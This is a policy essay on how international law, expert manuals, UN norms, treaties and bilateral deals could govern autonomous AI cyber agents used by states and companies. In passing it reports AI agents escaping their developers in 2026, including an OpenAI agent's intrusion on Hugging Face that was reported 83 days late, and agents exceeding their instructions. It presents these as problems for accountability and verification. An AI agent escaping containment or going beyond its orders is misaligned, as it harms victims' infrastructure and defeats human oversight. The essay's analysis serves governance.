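Schmitt replies in both Tallinn introductions that the experts acted in their personal capacity and that the text does not represent NATO, the centre or its sponsors. He adds that nobody from the centre tried to influence the second manual's conclusions. No published evidence contradicts him. But a sponsor influences a project by choosing its director and subject, even if it never interferes with the drafting.

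A better defence is that rules on cyber operations should be written by people who know how such operations work. A professor who has never advised a commander may write a precaution that nobody can carry out. This justifies including military lawyers, but it doesn't justify leaving out others who know the consequences, such as hospital engineers.

If sponsorship affected the content, we would expect the rules to favour states with strong cyber forces. The table compares some of the manual's rules and majority views with the positions of those who disagree.

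| Rule or majority view in Tallinn 2.0 | Effect on states with strong cyber forces | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty is a binding rule | Restricts them | Britain |
| Due diligence is a binding duty | Restricts them | Britain and the United States |
| Only the victim may take countermeasures | Restricts their help to allies | Estonia |
| Remote copying breaks no rule | Leaves them free | African Union |
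| A private group can commit an armed attack | Gives them more scope for self-defence | Huang |
| Disabling a computer is an attack only if it needs new parts | Leaves them free | France and the ICRC |
| Data is not an "object" | Leaves them free | A minority of the experts |

The first three rows are evidence that sponsors did not simply get what they wanted. Estonia hosts the centre and the United States was one of its sponsors, but soon after the manual came out, the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command attacked its position on sovereignty.

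The other four give the suspicion some support. The Estonian reviewer had already seen a similar pattern in the first manual, which held that a state could break through another state's firewalls without unlawfully intervening in its affairs. The reviewer wrote that such conclusions reflected the interests of the most technologically capable states. According to Kozyulin's summary, the ICRC counts as an "attack" any wartime operation that aims to disrupt a computer's functioning, however it does so. The ICRC's observers had no vote, and the majority chose a reading that leaves armed forces freer.

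None of this proves bias, because each view also has an ordinary legal explanation. The treaty uses the words "violence" and "objects", and a lawyer with no military connections could conclude that neither covers deleted data. The best candidate for a biased reading is the view on self-defence against private groups, since the International Court of Justice had described self-defence in 2004 as a response to an attack by a state. But the UN Charter does not specify who must carry out the attack. The evidence fits a group whose members found some arguments more natural because they knew the needs of armed forces well, but it does not show that a sponsor dictated a rule.

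The Lieber Manual is more exposed to this objection. More than ten countries sponsored the CCDCOE, whereas the Lieber Institute belongs to the army of one, the United States, which is also a leader in AI. In May 2026 the institute supported a symposium that the US Army's Transformation and Training Command helped to host. Participants discussed AI technologies that the military had recently fielded or was still developing. The drafters need to understand such systems, but they are learning about them partly from people whose job is to field them. Until the project publishes draft rules, outsiders cannot check them for the kind of leaning shown in the table.

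### Whether manuals let states stay silent

A respected manual can also do harm by giving foreign ministries less reason to answer the legal questions it covers. They can later accept or reject the experts' answers as it suits them. Deeks made this argument while the second Tallinn Manual was being prepared. She wrote that capable states such as the United States were content to say that existing law applied but had little incentive to explain how. The manuals might therefore get too much attention, because they did what states lacked "the time, energy, and will" to do. Schmitt and Sean Watts, who now direct the Lieber Manual together, had themselves complained that scholars and private organisations were outpacing states in developing the law of armed conflict.

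The record since then only partly supports this worry. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) describes how a UN expert group first recognised that the UN Charter applies to states' use of information technology in 2013, the year the first manual appeared. States kept negotiating, and dozens have published national positions. The manuals gave them something definite to accept or dispute. But governments have remained vague on some of the questions whose answers would restrict them most, and might have been just as vague without a manual.

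Poorer states have a different complaint. They may agree that someone should write the rules but object that others set the terms before they had spoken. This can happen without bad intent. According to his CV, Schmitt has co-directed cyber law courses since 2017 for several governments and for regional bodies, including the Organization of American States. An official who learns the subject from the Tallinn Manual's director will probably start from the questions in the manual. The African Union's position shows that states can still reject the manual's answers, but it came seven years after the second manual.

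AI makes this objection stronger because the Lieber Manual may appear before most governments have said anything about autonomous cyber operations, and they could then copy its text. The third Tallinn Manual, by contrast, will be able to draw on many national positions. Jonathan Kwik, one of the Lieber Manual's drafters, warned in Singapore of a growing gap between technologically advanced states and those that cannot or will not adopt AI. A state in the second group may have no engineers who can explain to its lawyers what an agent does.

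The planned consultations with states could help, particularly if governments receive the drafts early enough to ask their own experts. But a delegation that has not formed a view can do little more than edit the draft. Simon Chesterman, another speaker in Singapore, saw little interest among states in a strong global AI regulator, so delaying the manual would not necessarily produce anything better. The drafters could reduce the harm by noting beside each rule which governments had taken a position on it, so that no one mistakes a government's silence for agreement.

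### Evidence that companies and armed forces hold

Lawyers also need facts about the technology. The first Tallinn group included technical experts to keep the rules practical, and these experts could draw on a large body of public research. Independent specialists can analyze malware found on a victim's computer and publish what it does, as they did with Stuxnet.

An AI agent is harder to study from outside. A victim's logs may record what the agent did, but not what instructions it received, how often it had ignored similar instructions in testing, or what its developers changed afterwards. Companies usually hold that information, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, and armed forces hold it for the systems they run.

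Watts told the Singapore workshop that the manual's success depended on understanding both the technology and how armed forces use it. He listed four subjects under examination: how people and machines work together, how to classify data, why AI systems are hard to explain, and where they are vulnerable. The project works with AI companies and military research centres, which is a sensible response, but those who supply the evidence also have a stake in the conclusions. A company that sells agents to armed forces would prefer lawyers to regard an agent's departure from its orders as rare, and an army that uses the agents may want the same.

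Lawyers can apply some rules with little technical evidence about AI agents. If an agent destroys a power station, for example, they can recognise the damage without knowing how the model works. But to apply the duty to take feasible precautions, or the foreseeability test that some scholars use for unintended force, they need to know how often agents exceed their instructions and whether a stop command works.

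The move to AI strengthens this objection more than any of the others. More diverse membership would not answer it, because an expert from Kenya or China would need access to the test results as much as an American professor would. The drafters could ask companies and governments to share incident records with technical reviewers who have no contracts with either. They could also state in the commentary which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. Otherwise, a government that doubts a rule about what AI agents foreseeably do will have no way to check it.

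## Treaties, voluntary norms and bilateral deals compared with manuals

Unlike an expert manual, a treaty could oblige the states that join it to keep a person in charge of hacking agents and to make companies hand over their incident records. Voluntary norms and political promises are quicker to agree on, but nobody can enforce them in court. Governments have tried all of these approaches, but by December 2026 none had produced a binding international rule written for autonomous cyber operations.

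### The UN's norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. The norms express what states expect of one another but do not replace or alter their legal obligations. A state that ignores a norm may face criticism, but that alone does not oblige it to make reparation or entitle the affected state to take countermeasures.

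One of the norms covers critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that is contrary to their obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use. The norm covers only conduct that international law already forbids, so a government that denies there is a rule on sovereignty can also deny that the norm applies. It also seems to require intent, so a state whose defensive agent accidentally disables a foreign hospital's bookings has probably respected the norm, although on Schmitt's reading of sovereignty it may have broken the law.

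A working group open to all UN members continued the talks from 2021 to 2025. Its final report, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), created no norm on how governments may use AI agents. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, notes that the report mentions the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. WiredGov's *UN Norms* concludes that the report "broke little new ground" and that the 2015 agreement is still the most significant result of UN cyber negotiations.

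The group did leave some practical tools. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* lists a global directory of contact points that governments can use to reach one another during an incident, and a template for their messages. The directory could have given Australia an official to call in Washington about the Medicare breach, but the evidence was in OpenAI's records, and that official could have passed it on only if the company had shared it.

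The working group's successor is a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls its creation a major achievement but raises serious concerns about what states gave up to reach consensus. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the first substantive meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It covered international law on a single day, which also included a session for outside organisations and the start of the talks on confidence-building. The second Tallinn Manual's experts, by comparison, had three week-long sessions on the law alone.

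France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that discussed AI as a threat at that meeting. Delegates said AI automates the search for software flaws, speeds up operations and helps attackers with few resources. One of the Mechanism's two specialist groups, led by Australia and Egypt, will study how new technology affects critical infrastructure, so it could consider AI agents. But governments have objected to accrediting several outside organisations, and could use the same procedure to exclude an AI company that holds the best evidence.

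Hacking agents also risk being left out of every forum. Some delegates in New York wanted the Mechanism to avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI, while the UN's talks on autonomous weapons have focused on conventional weapons. According to UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, governing the use of AI in cyber operations does not clearly fit the UN's existing framework. One likely reason is that the framework is addressed to states, but private companies build the leading agents and ran most of those that escaped in 2026.

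### Voluntary principles for military AI

Armed forces have adopted separate principles for AI. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja 2025) compares seven sets, including those of NATO, Britain and the United States. About 60 states have endorsed a declaration that the United States sponsored in 2023, but China and Russia had not done so by the end of 2024. The declaration covers military AI capabilities in general, so it can reasonably extend to a hacking agent.

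The declaration is more useful than the cyber norms in one respect, because its signatories should be able to respond when a system behaves in ways they did not intend, for instance by switching it off. None of the Tallinn rules on sovereignty, intervention or force requires this. The declaration is not binding either, but Liivoja thinks such principles may help lawyers understand existing law or help states develop it. A manual's drafters could therefore cite the declaration as a sign of what careful governments consider feasible, but not as proof of a duty.

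*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, draws lessons from cyber security for future talks on military AI, including lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Confidence-building is probably the easiest of these to carry over. A government that already has a contact point for cyber incidents could add an engineer who knows how to stop its AI agents, without governments first having to agree on what counts as an attack.

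Accountability is harder. One of the 2015 norms is that states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. For an AI agent, that includes its instructions and logs, which the victim usually does not have. Under a useful version of the norm for AI, the state or company running the agent would be expected to keep those records and share them after an accident.

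A forum for such a norm is only beginning to take shape. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), they could lead to a permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance would probably make that difficult.

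### Two conventions on cyberspace

Russia has long wanted a treaty on information security. It published a draft in 2011 and sent the UN an updated outline in 2023, with a few co-sponsors including Belarus, North Korea and Syria. The treaty would turn principles such as state sovereignty and non-interference into binding obligations for cyberspace. Western governments prefer to apply existing law. They also worry that Russia's idea of "information security" covers online speech as well as attacks on computers, and that a government could therefore use the treaty to justify censorship.

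Such a treaty could settle some of the disputes in the Tallinn commentary for the states that joined it. If it made sovereignty a binding rule, a party could no longer argue, as Britain does, that no such rule exists. But Britain would be very unlikely to join on those terms, and the states have never agreed to start negotiations. The outline also does not solve the problem of verification, which is especially serious for software.

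The UN Convention against Cybercrime also began with a Russian proposal but has got much further. The General Assembly took up the proposal in 2019 and adopted the convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification and binds only the states that ratify it.

Each party must criminalize certain acts under its national law, including breaking into computers and damaging data, and must help other parties collect electronic evidence. This gives the convention more reach over private people than any manual has. If a criminal in one member state uses an AI agent to rob a hospital in another, the police can request the account records of whoever ran the agent. Those records may be the victim's best evidence of who gave the agent its instructions.

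The convention is much less useful against governments and accidents. It does not set out when a state is responsible for an intrusion, and a state is unlikely to help prosecute its own intelligence officers. Its main hacking offences require intent. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the Hugging Face intrusion, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply those offences to it. The convention's offence of supplying hacking tools applies to programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, which a general-purpose model is not. A country could still pass a stricter law on careless testing, but the convention does not require one.

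### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In November 2026 their review conference in Geneva considered whether to start negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed such weapons.

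*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

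A group of government experts now has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Even a voluntary text would carry more authority than any manual if 128 states accepted it, but Russia and the United States can both still prevent it from becoming law.

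Russia's positions on cyberspace and autonomous weapons are hard to reconcile. It wants a new treaty for cyberspace because it thinks lawyers cannot simply extend existing law to new technology, yet it considers existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons. The United States has been more consistent, resisting a new treaty on either subject.

Even a binding protocol might not cover a hacking agent. The expert group's report of September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify and select a target without an operator's intervention, "engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life". An agent that steals files or shuts down a bank falls outside this description. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not mention loss of life, so a lawyer could have argued that it covered an agent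 that wrecked a power station without killing anyone.

An agent that makes two trains collide is a closer case, because it does kill. A lawyer could call its malicious code a weapon, as the Tallinn experts did when they wrote a rule on reviewing cyber weapons. But the governments have given little sign that they intend to include such cases. UNIDIR's *Autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations* (2023) notes that the international discussions focus on conventional weapons. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) gives governments scenarios that cover "all domains (land, naval and air)", a list that omits cyberspace.

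Software could also be covered in another way. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the new wording no longer requires the parts of a system to be functionally integrated, only to operate together. Suppose an agent breaks into a city's traffic cameras, finds a general's car and sends its position to a drone that fires without human approval. On Sari's broad reading, the agent could count as a component of the weapon system, even though it damages nothing itself. It would not count if it sent the position to an officer who then decided whether to fire.

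### What the United States, China and Britain put in writing in 2026

Bilateral promises avoid the veto that holds up large conferences. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Both arrangements provide for talks but don't limit what a government may do with an AI agent.

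Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

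The public record therefore contains a channel, a dialogue and two governments' separate descriptions of a conversation. A lawyer could not use any of it to show that a cyber operation was unlawful. Even if both presidents had signed Bessent's version, it would leave much unsettled, because an officer who launches an agent and then leaves it unsupervised has been "involved" in what it does.

The incident channel may be the most useful part. If an American AI agent escaped into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by US Cyber Command, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the agent's developer would first have to notice the escape and tell the US government within hours. OpenAI took 83 days to email the Australian agency, so a channel between governments also needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report escapes quickly.

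Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. So far this is an agenda that no other state has agreed to in writing. Its plans for disclosure and independent checks address the lack of evidence that also troubles the drafters of manuals. But G20 commitments are usually political rather than legal, so each government would still have to pass laws to bind its companies.

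### A ban on autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon made a more specific proposal in "Cyberwar's New Frontier", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026. According to *In Foreign Affairs*, from their institute, IAPS, they regard autonomous cyber agents as a fundamentally new category of threat that existing legal frameworks were not designed to address. Participants in the Lieber Manual's workshops reached the opposite conclusion. According to the summary in Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, Rosen and Kraprayoon want Washington and Beijing to agree on a ban on autonomous attacks against critical infrastructure. They also propose rules on incident reporting and joint tools for keeping a crisis from escalating.

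A pledge between two powerful states could restrain their armed forces and give them a reason to act together against criminals, so the summary's own objection that criminals would never comply is true but not decisive. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) see autonomous cyber weapons as a credible route to catastrophe. If they are right, even a partial restraint would be worth having. The larger difficulties are defining a breach of the ban and detecting one.

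The word "autonomous" causes the most trouble. Even in the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved the most important steps. If one human approval is enough to take an operation outside the ban, a government can comply by having an officer press a key to approve it. If a person must understand and approve each step that causes damage, the ban would cover many more operations, but the victim of a blackout could not tell from its own computers whether anyone had given that approval.

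"Attack" is also unclear. States often enter each other's infrastructure long before a war so they can disable it later. A ban that covers only damage would let both countries fill each other's power grids with agents that wait for an order, but if it also covers entry, it would prohibit a great deal of spying, which neither country is likely to give up.

The two governments would then have to decide whether the ban still applied in wartime. The law of armed conflict sometimes allows an army to attack a power station, so a ban that applied in war could forbid an agent from switching the station off for a day while leaving a pilot free to bomb it. The governments would also have to decide whether the ban covered accidents. If it covered only deliberate acts, a state could describe any failed operation as an escape. If it covered all escapes, the United States would have to answer for the mistakes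 of private companies, which it has so far avoided.

Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but an agent is a file that someone can copy in seconds and run in any data centre. To search for one, Chinese inspectors would need access to the most secret American military networks, where they would also see the software flaws the United States was keeping for its own use. American inspectors would have the same advantage in China, so neither government could accept such inspections.

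The governments could instead check particular incidents. Each could keep logs of its agents' instructions and actions and regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs. After an unexplained blackout, the accused state could show the relevant logs to a neutral expert, who would check them against the fingerprint. This would reveal later tampering, but not a second agent whose logs the state had never fingerprinted.

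An earlier agreement suggests what a pledge can achieve without inspections. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Private firms could at least track the thefts, which leave traces in victims' networks, but they would have no similar way to count human approvals inside a foreign military.

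In peacetime, an operation that physically wrecks a foreign power grid already breaks the UN Charter's ban on force, whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps. The proposed ban adds a restriction on autonomy, which outsiders cannot observe. The two governments might do better to promise not to damage listed infrastructure in peacetime, whether through people or agents, and to report escapes quickly. A victim can see damage, although it would still have to establish who caused it. Even this may be unrealistic while, as Kraprayoon and Ee point out, American strategy promotes AI agents for disruption as well as defence.

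### Whether manuals prepare treaties or replace them

History offers some support for the idea that manuals prepare the way for treaties. The Oxford Manual of 1880 was written in the hope that governments would use it, and states drew on it for the rules on land war that they adopted at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. But by then governments had already decided that they wanted a treaty. The San Remo Manual is at least as thorough, yet after more than thirty years states have not followed it with a new treaty on naval war. A good manual saves negotiators work once states want a treaty, but it does not persuade states to negotiate one.

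An expert text can also take a treaty's place. States have never turned the Articles on State Responsibility into a convention, yet courts and governments regularly rely on them. Many lawyers prefer this, because a diplomatic conference might reopen points that now seem settled. The Articles can serve in place of a treaty because most of them restate law that states accept. An expert text could not do the same for a duty to keep logs or to obtain human approval before an AI agent causes damage, because these duties would be new and repeated citation would not make them existing law.

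The talks on autonomous weapons suggest how manuals and treaties could complement each other. Persi Paoli and colleagues report earlier UNIDIR research which found that many disagreements about these weapons come from older disputes over the law of armed conflict. States were not ready to settle on one interpretation, but they were interested in concrete measures to help armed forces comply. A manual is well suited to explaining the old disputes, while a treaty could require the measures even if the disputes remain unresolved. For example, two allies that disagree about the meaning of "attack" could still promise to fit their agents with a working stop command.

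The fear that manuals crowd out treaties has some basis in Geneva too, where Russia relied on the claim that existing law was enough. If the Lieber Manual endorses that claim in general terms, opponents of a treaty will quote it. The manual had not been published in November 2026, but opponents did not need it then because the consensus rule gave them enough power. The manual could just as easily help supporters of a treaty, who will have expert evidence of a gap in existing law if its commentary admits that the drafters found no rule requiring a person to be able to stop an agent.

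The table compares the routes as they stood in December 2026.

| Route | Binding force | Speed | Participation | Verification | Reach over private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert manuals | None, except where a rule restates existing law | About four to six years per edition | Invited experts, who may consult states | None | Very little |
| UN cyber norms | None | Eleven norms in 2015, little since | All UN members | None | Only through national measures |
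| Military AI principles | None | A few years | About 60 states for the US declaration | None | Indirect, through what armed forces buy |
| Russia's proposed convention | Would bind its parties | No negotiations since the 2011 draft | A few co-sponsors | Unresolved | Only through national law |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Five years from mandate to adoption | Open to all states | Meetings of the parties, no inspections | Strong for deliberate crimes, weak for accidents |
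| Autonomous-weapons instrument | Undecided | Over ten years of talks, two more planned | 128 parties, each with a veto | Undecided | Slight, and probably none for most hacking agents |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No limits on operations | Announced after one summit | Two states | None announced | Depends on companies reporting to their government |
| Proposed US-China ban | Depends on its form | Quick if both leaders want it | Two states | Very weak for autonomy, better for damage | None unless it covers escapes |
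| Manchester Compact | Probably political only | Planned for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Independent checks proposed | Potentially good, if governments pass laws |
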